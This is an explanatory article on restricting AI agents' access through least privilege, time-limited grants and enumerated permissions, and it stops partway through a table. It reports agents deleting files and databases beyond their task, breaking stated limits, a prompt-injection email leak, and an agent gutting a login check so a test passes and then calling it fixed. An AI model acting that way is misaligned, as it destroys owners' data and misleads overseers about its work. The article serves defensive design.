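# Access grants for AI agents: least privilege, time limits, permission ladders and named approvers

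## Agents, credentials and the principle of least privilege

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what to which data and systems. Organisations developed it for people who log in and for conventional programs that run fixed code. An AI agent differs from both because it is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions, such as querying a database, editing a file or sending an email, whereas a simple chatbot only writes answers. An agent acts through access that someone has given it, and that access largely determines what it can damage. Organisations set these limits with access grants, each of which is a recorded permission for one agent to perform specified actions on specified resources, including who granted it and when it ends.

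A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs at its request. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, and the model writes a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The surrounding program, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result, which the model processes before producing its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls each such request a tool invocation, whether it reads or writes data. A read changes nothing, but it can be the first step in a leak. The review cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. A growing share of those tools perform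 actions.

When an agent uses a tool, the service the tool connects to, such as a mail server, has to establish who is making the request. A credential is proof of identity, such as a password, a cryptographic key or a token. Authentication is the process of checking that credential. Authorisation is the separate decision about whether the requester may perform a particular action, so an agent can be authenticated and still be refused. A token is a credential that an authorisation server issues, usually for a limited time, and that a program attaches to its requests. A scope limits what a token permits, such as reading mail without sending it. A role is a named set of permissions, such as "billing clerk", that an administrator assigns to every account doing that work. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a user grant a program access through a scoped token, so the program never needs the user's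 password.

In a careful design, the harness keeps the token and never passes it to the model, so the model can't leak it. The model can still send the harness requests that misuse the token, so the token's permissions matter.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protecting stored data. One of them, least privilege, requires every program and user to work with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. For example, a program that cannot delete records will not delete them through a bug. They also argued that when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the programs that hold it.

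Security guidance from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, describes an agent that recommends products to customers from a database. The agent needs to read the products table, but it does not need access to other tables or the ability to insert, update or delete anything. A database account with all of those powers would produce the same recommendations, so nobody would notice the extra permissions until something went wrong.

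Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that breaks one deserves careful review but may still be acceptable. Another of their eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. Surapani and colleagues apply this to agents, arguing that the system should check each tool invocation rather than let a broad credential issued at start-up authorize everything that follows.

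Least privilege concerns how much authority a program has, while a second classic problem concerns whose authority it is using. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story, which Hardy called nearly true, from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its engineers had altered a compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, to record statistics about its own use in a file called STAT. That file was in a system directory, so the engineers gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could also tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one user supplied the name of the company's billing file, BILL, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing data.

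The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for which file. The engineers first added a command to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and proves the right to use it. The user gives the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name, and a user with no right to the billing file has no ticket for it.

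Least privilege would have protected the billing file, since the compiler needed to write to only one file but had permission for a whole directory. But Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. With permission for STAT alone, the compiler would still have destroyed the statistics if a user typed that name. A smaller grant reduces the loss but doesn't resolve the confusion about whose authority is being used.

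Agents are easy to misdirect because the misdirection can arrive as ordinary prose. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a form of the confused deputy problem, in which the agent acts on untrusted content with the user's authority. When an agent has permission to read an inbox, for example, anyone can send it instructions by email.

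### The access grant as a record

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, gives a one-line example of a grant that lets agent X read three named tables for ten minutes while working on task T. A grant written out as a record has seven parts. The sample record below shows them for another of Silverlock's examples, a nightly job that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers. The times and the name are invented.

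| Part | Specimen entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Ledger-reconciliation agent, run of 4 December 2026 |
| Action | Read |
| Resource | Ledgers A and B in the production finance database |
| Conditions | Only for the nightly reconciliation task, and only through the approved database tool |
| Start | 02:00 |
| Expiry | 02:10, or the end of the task if that comes sooner |
| Grantor | R. Lindqvist, owner of the finance ledgers |

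The same job also fetches the processor's report and posts a short summary to a messaging channel. These are different actions on different resources, so each needs its own entry. A single record with "read, write" in one field and "ledgers, channel" in another would permit every combination, including writing to the ledgers. The system refuses anything the record does not name.

In Silverlock's design, a person approves a template for each kind of task, and the system issues a new, short-lived grant from it at every run, so R. Lindqvist does not have to get up at two in the morning to approve one. The number of policies to maintain grows with the number of distinct tasks, regardless of how often each one runs. Because each grant has a start and an expiry, this is a form of just-in-time access, meaning permission that exists only while a task needs it.

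The grantor field helps investigators after an incident. In guidance from July 2026, Microsoft describes investigations that stall because the logs record which tool ran but not who authorised the action or under what role. It recommends giving each agent a named owner and a written purpose, and logging the agent's identity, the role and scope in use, the resource, the action, the time, and the user on whose behalf the agent acted. Most of those entries have a counterpart in the grant, so an investigator can compare the two to see whether the agent stayed within its permission.

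### Authority and autonomy

The record above specifies the agent's authority, meaning what it may do, but not its autonomy, meaning how independently it may do it. The two vary separately. An agent that prepares supplier payments but waits for a person to release each one has a good deal of authority and little autonomy. One that tidies its own scratch folder unattended has little authority but is highly autonomous.

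OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* distinguishes between excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy in agents. Functionality is what the agent's tools can do, and permissions are what downstream systems allow those tools to do. Autonomy is excessive when high-impact actions go ahead without independent approval. The term "authority" here covers the first two.

OWASP gives the example of a personal assistant that summarises incoming email, using a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could stop this attack by choosing a tool that only reads mail, connecting to the mailbox with a read-only OAuth token, or requiring the user to press "send" on every draft.

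These changes are not equally strong. The read-only token prevents sending even if the tool contains a forgotten sending function, because the mail server refuses the request. For this reason, OWASP recommends enforcing authorisation in the downstream system rather than relying on the model to judge what it may do. Requiring a click on "send" leaves the authority to send in place and relies on the user to read each draft. That risk is unnecessary for a summariser, which never needs to send anything. An assistant that answers mail does need to send, so the control has to limit its autonomy. A permission ladder, an ordered set of levels from reading only to acting alone, is one way to assign autonomy to each kind of action.

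OWASP replaced the 2025 list with a new edition in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, excessive agency rose from sixth place to third, and the new edition kept the division into functionality, permissions and autonomy. OWASP's announcement (2026) describes the edition as the first to test expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. In the announcement, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, says that opinion and the incident record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Zenity has a commercial interest in that finding, though it is broadly consistent with the 2025 list's reasoning.

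OWASP also keeps a separate list for agents, the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Its entry on identity and privilege abuse covers leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. The security company Aikido reports that the list adds a principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege by giving an agent only the autonomy that a safe and bounded task requires.

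### Why neither staff accounts nor service accounts fit

Most organisations already have access rules for staff accounts and for service accounts, and it would be convenient to put agents under one of these sets. A staff account belongs to a person who logs in each morning and works at human speed, and a manager might review its permissions every quarter. A service account belongs to long-lived software, such as a payroll system, and often has broad scopes and a key that administrators seldom replace.

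Silverlock gives four reasons why agents suit neither. An agent's task may last only minutes, so a service account's key stays in memory, log files or configuration settings after the work ends, and a thief can reuse it. Agents also work at machine speed, so one with a database connection and internet access can copy a table to an outside address before monitoring designed for human behaviour has finished taking its sample.

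The third reason is that an agent's next action depends partly on whatever text it has just read, whereas a payroll program does what its code dictates. Developers often write instructions such as "do not access production" into an agent's prompt, but these influence the model without blocking anything. The 2026 OWASP edition, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, advises designers to assume that the model's instructions will eventually fail and to limit what the model can reach. OWASP ranks prompt injection first, although it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting injection hard enough to keep clean cases out of public databases, which is plausible but difficult to check. Even if injection is rare, limits should be enforced outside the model because an attack is possible and can do serious harm when it succeeds.

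Fourth, delegation can cause a system to lose track of who made the original request and what that person was entitled to. For example, an agent may call a tool that calls another agent, which then calls a service on that person's behalf.

Silverlock's case comes from a company that sells network controls, and it rests on reasoning about design, without measurements. Each of the four properties also has precedents, since ordinary scripts run at machine speed and attackers use the text of phishing emails to steer employees. The older account types lack a set of rules for all four at once. Surapani and colleagues similarly argue that the security principles in their own subject are old and that the failures come from the combination.

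### The agent's own identity and the user's authority

An agent can act under its own identity or with the authority of the user it works for. Microsoft observes that teams consistently fail to say which of these their agent does, or whether it does both. Whose authority the agent uses determines who is accountable for an action and which approvals the action needed.

An agent with its own identity has an owner and its own account and permissions. This suits the nightly ledger job, which runs when no user is present. It causes problems when one agent with broad access serves many people. OWASP describes a tool that should read only the current user's documents but connects through a privileged account with access to everyone's. An employee could then ask for a file they have no right to open, and the agent, like Hardy's compiler, could use its own access to fetch it.

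Borrowed authority closes that gap, because the document store refuses whatever the user could not do alone. But a user's authority is usually much wider than the task requires. An assistant that schedules meetings for a finance director doesn't need the director's access to payroll. Borrowed authority can also make the log ambiguous. If it shows only the director's name, nobody can tell later whether the director or the assistant deleted a file. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry on identity abuse, calls this an "attribution gap" and says true least privilege is impossible for an agent without a distinct identity.

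The more careful designs use both. A standard called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange lets an authorisation server issue a narrower token in return for an existing one, and a field in the new token, named "act", identifies the agent that is currently acting. Silverlock then computes the agent's permissions as an intersection. If T is the set of permissions in the approved task template, U the set that the user holds and S the set that the agent service holds, the run receives at most

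G = T ∩ U ∩ S

and the owners of the resources may subtract more. Suppose the template allows an agent to read ledgers A, B and C, the user may read A, B and D, and the agent service may read B, C and D. The run can read ledger B and nothing else. Neither a powerful user nor a powerful agent can widen the result.

Silverlock and Microsoft differ over how long an agent's identity should last. Silverlock uses "agent" to mean a single run of a single task, with a credential that expires when the run ends. Microsoft advises against creating a new identity for every task. It recommends a stable identity that administrators can manage, with time limits on the roles, tokens and approvals attached to it. The practical difference is small because both approaches make permissions temporary, but Microsoft's gives an organisation one lasting identity to review, suspend or delete.

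Longer delegation chains are harder to manage. Surapani and colleagues distinguish five layers of authority: the user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts, and the services they call. In a well-formed system, authority can only shrink as it passes down these layers. In practice, a main agent with high privileges may pass its full access to a sub-agent that needs a fraction of it, which PointGuard AI lists among the common forms of identity abuse. Token Exchange can nest one "act" field inside another to preserve the names of earlier agents in the chain for later attribution. Silverlock concedes that existing mechanisms handle one step of delegation better than many, and that they work poorly when several people direct the same agent.

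## Why an agent's access should be restricted

Restricting an agent takes effort and sometimes stops it from doing useful work, so the practice needs a justification. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Agents sometimes over-reach, which means taking actions outside what the user asked for or authorised, even if their credentials allow it.
2. Written instructions do not enforce a limit.
3. The authority an agent holds sets a ceiling on the damage it can do.
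4. Restriction costs less than it saves.

Organisations should apply least privilege to their agents if four claims are true: agents sometimes over-reach or can be misdirected, instructions in the prompt don't reliably stop them, narrower credentials reduce the damage they can do, and the drawbacks of restricting access don't outweigh the benefits. The evidence on over-reach and on written instructions is fairly good. The claim about drawbacks is harder to establish in general, because they depend on which permission the organisation takes away.

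### How often agents over-reach

An agent can overreach without an attacker. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied this in agents that write and edit software on a developer's computer. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish and two belong to the project. The fifth looks like an old leftover, but it holds the only copy of the credentials for the live system. Three of the four products tested deleted it.

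Their benchmark has 500 scenarios, each an ordinary request that an agent can complete without exceeding it. Each scenario contains traps, which are fixed rules that check the files and logs after a run for particular out-of-scope actions, such as deleting that fifth file or taking a password from the user's command history. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap. About 7,500 runs covered four products and six language models, though not every combination. A product here is the harness around the model, so the same model can run inside several of them. Three models ran in all four products, with these rates of over-reach:

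| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

Qu and colleagues classify OpenHands as a product that asks before continuing, and the other three products as permissive. OpenHands over-reached in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, and the permissive products in 5.4% to 27.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 over-reached in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands and 27.7% inside Claude Code, so the choice of product can matter more than the choice of model. Despite over-reaching less, OpenHands completed slightly more tasks than the others.

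The reason for the gap is less clear. Qu and colleagues attribute it to how each product controls permissions, but they had turned off the confirmation prompts in every product so that runs could proceed without anyone there to approve or refuse requests. The gap probably comes from something else in the design, such as standing instructions that lead the model to stop when it is unsure. The experiment shows that product design has a large effect, but it did not test approval prompts.

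Two people also relabelled 50 of the runs by hand. The rules had flagged 25 of these as overeager, and the human verdict was the same for 19 of them. The people found no overeager runs among the other 25, so the published rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

OpenHands looks worse on a second benchmark, *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), which counts 11 kinds of misbehaviour across about 7,400 tasks built from 115 real code repositories. Its most striking figure, 98.5%, is for agents misreading which other files a piece of code depends on, which is ordinary incompetence. Deleting files without being asked is closer to over-reach. Agents did this in at most 0.5% of runs when the task was to write code. When the task was to move, add or delete files, OpenHands did it in 8.5% to 17.0% of runs, depending on the model, and another product, smolagents, did it in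 8.0% to 24.0%. An agent's record on one kind of work is therefore a poor guide to its record on another.

Newer models have since replaced most of those in both benchmarks, so the figures are not forecasts for today's agents. Reviews of test runs from summer 2026 do not give a general rate either, as Centrum.cz's *Nadella z Microsoftu chce, aby šla AI kdykoli vypnout* reports three intrusions into real systems in 141,006 Anthropic runs and ten problem runs out of 122 at the UK AI Security Institute. The benchmarks do support the weaker claim that agents over-reach often enough to plan for, which is sufficient reason to restrict their access.

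### What written instructions achieve

The easiest response to over-reach is to tell the agent what is off limits. Qu and colleagues tested this on 76 hand-picked scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one included a paragraph stating the authorised scope. Claude Code running GLM-4.6 over-reached in 0.0% of runs with the paragraph and 17.1% without it. Removing the paragraph raised the rate from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

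Stating the scope explicitly had a much smaller effect in the main set of 500 scenarios, where the wording of the request, the number of files and several other features also varied. Claude Code's over-reach rate in that set was only 2.6 to 3.1 percentage points lower with an explicit statement than with none, a difference small enough to be chance. Qu and colleagues treat the earlier, larger effect as an upper bound. Stating the scope is worth doing because it takes only a sentence and sometimes helps a lot, but agents still over-reached in more than one in ten runs where the scope was explicit. In one such run, while cleaning up a directory, OpenHands removed a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" and a database script that the company needed for compliance.

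*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tests written limits more severely. In each of its 30 tasks, the agent can reach the goal only by crossing a boundary. The tasks imitate penetration tests, in which a client hires someone to attack its systems within agreed boundaries. In one task, the agent has an ordinary help-desk account and must check whether that account can read a restricted ticket. The instructions forbid changing who owns a ticket, but the agent can read this one only by reassigning it to itself, which the software allows.

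An agent could obtain the secret code only by breaking the rule, so one that respected the limit had to stop and report failure. Across eight models, agents handed in the code in between 4.4% and 32.2% of runs. In other runs, agents broke the rule without producing the code. Caldwell and colleagues had an AI judge read the full logs to find these, which raised the estimated share of runs that broke the rule to between 13% and 66%, depending on the model. The judge's only observed error was flagging some innocent runs. Results did not differ significantly between limits given in a casual message and limits given in a formal document with headed lists of what was in and out of scope.

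Caldwell and colleagues note that these rates are higher than one should expect in ordinary work, because most tasks have a legitimate route to the goal. But agents do meet dead ends, and limits matter most when they do. In the help-desk task, the prohibition existed only in the agent's instructions, while the server accepted the reassignment from anyone using that account. If an administrator had removed the account's permission to make the reassignment, the same attempt would have produced an error message.

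Agents may break a rule openly. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) examined agents that make purchases for a company whose policy requires certified vendors. Under pressure to save money, the agents treated the policy as one factor to weigh against others and explained why they had set it aside. Someone who reads the explanation can catch the violation, but usually after the purchase has gone through.

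### The PocketOS deletion

An agent that ignores written rules can do only as much damage as its access allows. In a well-known case on 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ignored its rules and deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting provider.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Crane reports that the agent was working in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. The agent hit a credential that did not match and set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, the disk that holds a database.

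*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, explains how the agent was able to delete the volume. The agent found a long-lived Railway token stored on the user's machine. The token was account-scoped, the broadest type Railway issues, so it worked for everything in the account. The agent used it to send a single `volumeDelete` request to Railway's API, the interface programs use to give the service commands. The token was valid and the command was permitted, so Railway's servers carried it out at once. A person who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the API offered no such delay. The deletion also made the volume's backups appear to be gone. Crane says the whole incident took nine seconds.

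The harm was a long weekend of disruption for PocketOS and its customers, because Railway recovered the database from separate off-site copies it kept for disasters. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) carries Crane's confirmation, dated 27 April. Crane wrote before the recovery, when the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old and Crane was helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Reports from those first days therefore describe a permanent loss. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that months of data were wiped out, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists "significant data loss".

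Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and understandably but wrongly assumed it could do nothing else. Abdelwahab lists narrower types of access, contrary to Crane's claim that Railway had no scoped tokens and that every token could do everything. They include tokens for one workspace, tokens for one project (which a user can narrow further to one environment, such as staging), and OAuth access with specific permissions. Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious.

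Crane's complaint is still partly valid. Apart from OAuth, Railway's token types differ in which systems a token can reach, but Abdelwahab does not describe them as differing in what it can do there. A token limited to staging would have protected the production database. But if Crane needed to change production domains, a token limited to production might still have been able to delete production volumes.

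PocketOS did have written rules. When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it quoted one that prohibited destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover storage volumes. The writer of a prohibition has to foresee each dangerous action, whereas the writer of an enumerated grant, which lists the permitted actions and refuses the rest, only has to know the task. Crane published the agent's explanation as a confession, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model generates such text in response to the question and may have no reliable access to what produced its earlier action. Crane's conclusion that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing" holds even if the explanation is inaccurate.

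The case complicates the claim that an agent's authority limits the damage, because nobody had given the agent this token. PocketOS gave Cursor access to a developer's files, and one of them contained a credential for everything at Railway. An agent's real authority therefore includes every credential it can find. A credential's blast radius is everything its misuse could damage, which for this token was the whole account. A list of the permissions PocketOS deliberately granted the agent would have omitted the most important one. Railway now recommends connecting agents through a server that issues short-lived tokens for projects the user selects and leaves nothing on the disk.

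An agent's authority limits the damage it can do, but the actual damage also depends on whether its actions can be undone. Railway's other change, announced in *Changelog #0288*, keeps volumes deleted through the API recoverable for 48 hours, as on the website. The same token can still issue the same command, but the owner now has two days to notice. Reversibility is therefore one test of how much independence to allow an agent.

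An access limit also works only as long as the software enforcing it does, so a narrow grant offers less protection against an agent that can break that software than against one that uses its credentials badly. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* reports OpenAI's disclosure that its models had bypassed isolation controls and reached the internet during cybersecurity tests.

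### The Cost Explorer outage

A second incident led to a public argument about whether to blame the agent or its permissions. In December 2025, an interruption hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, linked it to Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon makes and sells. According to the newspaper's account, as relayed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour outage followed, mainly in China. Employees told the newspaper it was at least the second disruption in recent months involving the company's AI tools.

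Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, that no customer had enquired about it, and that the claim of a second event was entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that it was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". The spokesperson said the engineer involved was using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation before acting unless users configure it otherwise.

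The two accounts are compatible because the deletion required both a broad role and Kiro's choice of fix, and each side named one of these as the cause. Amazon does not deny that Kiro took part. It says the same problem could arise with any developer tool, and Engadget quotes it calling the involvement of AI a coincidence. A narrower role would have blocked the deletion whatever Kiro tried, and the broad role would have done no harm if Kiro had chosen a gentler fix.

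Calling the incident an "AI error" makes whoever built the agent responsible for fixing the problem, while "access-control error" makes whoever configured the role responsible. Amazon did both, but it sells only the agent, and customers deciding whether to buy Kiro would want to know about an AI error. Amazon therefore had a commercial reason to prefer the second label. Its comparison with other developer tools is only partly right, because an ordinary script with that role could have deleted the environment only if somebody had written the command to delete it.

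Amazon's description is more useful, though, for deciding how to set up an agent, because an organisation can quickly narrow a role but can't retrain the model. Amazon itself responded by requiring peer review for access to production systems. The Stack points out that Amazon did not say who counts as a peer. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe* quotes a similar verdict on PocketOS from Darren Guccione, chief executive of the password-management company Keeper Security, who called it "an access control failure enabled by unconstrained autonomy". Guccione has products to sell, but his description covers both conditions.

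Amazon itself says that broad permissions turned a bad decision into the outage. The evidence of over-reach is much weaker, because that claim comes from unnamed employees and the company denies it.

### When restriction is worth its cost

Suppose an agent misuses its access in a fraction *p* of its tasks. Let *W* be the average loss from such misuse with wide access, *N* the loss with narrow access, and *C* the extra cost per task of the narrow grant, including any work it prevents. Restriction pays when

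*p* × (*W* − *N*) > *C*

Nobody knows *p*, the probability of misuse per task, with any precision. The benchmarks count trespasses of all sizes, most of which would cost little. The formula is still useful because it gives a break-even point. Suppose, using invented figures, that narrow access would cut the loss from a misuse from £200,000 to £2,000. If restricting access costs £2 of staff time per task, it pays for itself when misuse occurs more than once in 99,000 tasks. If the restrictions regularly block the agent and fixing this takes £60 of an engineer's time per task, misuse has to occur more than once in 3,300 tasks.

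The burden of restricting a permission depends mainly on whether the task needs it. Changing web domains never requires deleting a database, so removing that power from the PocketOS token would have required only choosing a better token, though Railway had made that harder than it should have been. Restriction is almost obviously worthwhile for permissions like that one, but much less obviously so for permissions that the agent needs occasionally and unpredictably.

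The LessWrong post *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* describes AI developers who plan to let their agents work only with small, carefully locked-down systems. A commenter doubts that this is realistic, arguing that if companies want agents to do engineering and research from start to finish, the agents will need roughly the same privileges as an employee, and that a person will become the bottleneck wherever they lack them.

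The objection is good and will become stronger as agents take on longer jobs. An agent that works unattended for a day will need more kinds of access than one that fixes a single bug, and its user will find it harder to predict which kinds. But an agent that needs an employee's privileges at some point during a job does not need them the whole time. A well-run company does not give every engineer permanent permission to delete the production database, and engineers who have to delete it can get just-in-time access. The commenter's bottleneck appears when a person has to grant each extension by hand. How much delay this causes depends on how well someone can predict what a task will require.

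Do and colleagues offer some evidence that agents can be controlled without reducing their performance. They gave agents CODE-KIT, a set of purpose-built tools with written guidelines on avoiding misbehaviour. Average misbehaviour fell by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands, and agents in both frameworks completed more tasks. They argue that the failures come from how agents use their tools, so they should be fixed in the tools more than in the prompt. Because CODE-KIT changed both the tools and the prompt, the main result doesn't show how much each contributed. CODE-KIT also guided agents towards better actions without withdrawing any credentials, so it is only indirect evidence about whether narrower access would reduce performance.

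### Treating models as insiders

Organisations already face a version of this problem with their own staff, who need access to valuable systems and could misuse it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the comparison in an essay of 10 October 2026, "Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era". He wrote that companies should treat models as insider risks, not because they are "necessarily malicious" but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised (quoted in Financial Express, *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*).

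Engineers can usually trace the behaviour of conventional software to particular lines of code, but they can't yet do the same for a model. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, therefore wants controls placed outside the model, where they don't depend on what is happening inside it. Clubic's *Pour le patron de Microsoft, l'IA ne doit pas rester une boite* lists the measures that companies already use for staff with extensive access: they verify identity, limit privileges, log activity and keep systems separate. According to NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026), Nadella also wants companies to ensure that a model cannot grant itself further permissions and that an authorised person can stop it in the middle of a task.

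An agent's mistakes and attacks on the agent call for much the same limits. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) observes that AI systems can misbehave badly when nobody is attacking them, and that attackers can also craft input that produces the result they want. The PocketOS agent deleted the volume by mistake, but its token would also have allowed the deletion if a prompt injection had caused it. A company can restrict the token without having to predict which will happen.

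The comparison between agents and employees is imperfect. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting the access that came with it. That fits a dishonest employee better than an agent that misreads a task. An employee may also hesitate before a drastic step because they have a career to lose. Abdelwahab notes that a person who notices their own mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to keep going and can make things worse. And a company may run hundreds of copies of one model, all liable to make the same mistake on the same day. These differences are mostly reasons for tighter limits than a company would set for its staff. Microsoft sells AI models and the infrastructure to run them, so it benefits if customers believe that good controls make powerful models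 safe to deploy. But the reasoning doesn't depend on who offers it, and security teams applied it to people long before agents existed.

### Permitted and appropriate actions

The hardest problem that agents share with human insiders is that access rules can allow the harmful act. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a paper from Apollo Research, uses an American definition of insider risk as the threat that someone will use "authorized access, wittingly or unwittingly" to do harm. An agent can stay within its permissions and still do something no sensible owner would want, because a rule can permit an action that is inappropriate in the circumstances.

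Qu and colleagues published a run in which a user asked Claude Code to make a failing test pass. The test was failing because the function that checks whether visitors have logged in was rejecting everyone. The agent rewrote the function to let everyone through, left a comment saying that an authentication check "would go here", and reported that the problem was fixed. The agent had permission to edit that code, and a real repair might have required editing the same function, so no rule about which files it may change could have blocked one edit and allowed the other.

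An agent sometimes doesn't know the fact that makes an action wrong. For example, an agent with permission to email documents to a client may not know that the recipient left the client's company last week. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that could not see the facts they needed to apply their organisation's policy. They violated the policy in 286 of 300 risky cases. Adding the policy to the prompt, while still withholding the facts, reduced violations to 122 of 300. Agents that also had the facts might well have avoided more.

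A more precise grant can block some inappropriate actions that a broader one would allow. For example, a company can let a customer-service agent issue refunds only up to £100, and only on orders that the warehouse has marked as returned. The second condition is checked against the company's records, so it works even if the agent doesn't know whether the order was returned. But someone has to think of each condition in advance, and judgements such as whether a login check still works are hard to write as conditions.

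Narrow access limits how far an agent's mistakes can spread, even when the agent is doing permitted work. An agent rewriting a login check might introduce a flaw. If it can edit only a separate copy of the code and can't release that copy to customers, the flaw stays there until somebody reviews the change. Business Standard's account of Nadella's essay applies the same idea to transactions, which a company can let a model recommend without letting it approve or execute them.

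Other controls have to cover what remains. Apollo Research recommends that governments test models before deploying them and keep evaluating and monitoring them in use, as they already do for people in sensitive posts. Human approval is another option, although reviewers let through some requests they should refuse. All of these controls are easier to apply when the agent can do less. A reviewer can manage to check proposed edits to one copy of the code, but a reviewer watching everything an account-wide token can do would have to notice a nine-second deletion as it happened.

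## Listing what an agent may do

An organisation can restrict an agent by giving it a role, such as "customer support", a list of forbidden actions, or an enumerated grant, which lists every permitted action and resource. Refusing anything the grant does not list is called default refusal, or default deny.

Listing what an agent may do and listing what it may not do differ most when someone makes a mistake. Suppose a shop's support agent has to look up orders and issue refunds. If a list of permitted actions omits order lookup, the agent fails on its first task and somebody fixes the list that day. If a list of forbidden actions omits changes to customers' bank details, the agent still does its job and the gap stays open until something goes wrong.

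Roles tend to grow. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the agent only needs to read. When the job later expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, the team grants wider access than it meant to and never revisits the decision. Microsoft recommends building each role around a single task, such as creating a draft ticket, which makes the role close to an enumerated grant.

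### Other routes to the same effect

A forbidden list bans particular actions, but the organisation wants to prevent an effect, and software usually offers several ways to produce it. If the shop bans its agent from using the refund tool, the agent could still try to satisfy an angry customer by sending a gift card or applying a 100% discount to a replacement order. The agent needn't be malicious to do this, because agents are useful partly because they look for another route when one is closed. PocketOS had a rule against destructive git commands, and its agent deleted a storage volume. Every new tool also adds routes that the list's author has to think of, whereas under an enumerated grant the system refuses a new tool until somebody adds it.

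A list of permitted actions can still permit too much if one entry is too powerful. A shell can start almost any program on the machine, so an entry such as "Run a shell command" may permit most of what the list leaves out. A database tool that accepts any query has a similar problem. Each entry has to be narrow enough for a reader to tell what it allows.

Default refusal also assumes that denying access leaves the system in a safe state, an assumption that Massacci, of the University of Trento, makes explicit. It can fail when an agent is partway through a task. If an agent cancels a customer's order and the system then refuses to let it create the replacement, the customer is left with no order. The list should therefore cover the whole task, including the steps needed to undo it.

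### Five levels of detail

An enumerated grant can be more or less detailed. The table uses an invented case in which a customer has returned a $60 kettle and wants a refund.

| Level | What the grant allows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | Order lookup, refund, message to the customer | Account deletion, discounts |
| Individual calls | A refund in this customer's session | The same refund in another customer's session |
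| Arguments | An amount under $500 on an order from the last 90 days | A larger amount or an older order |
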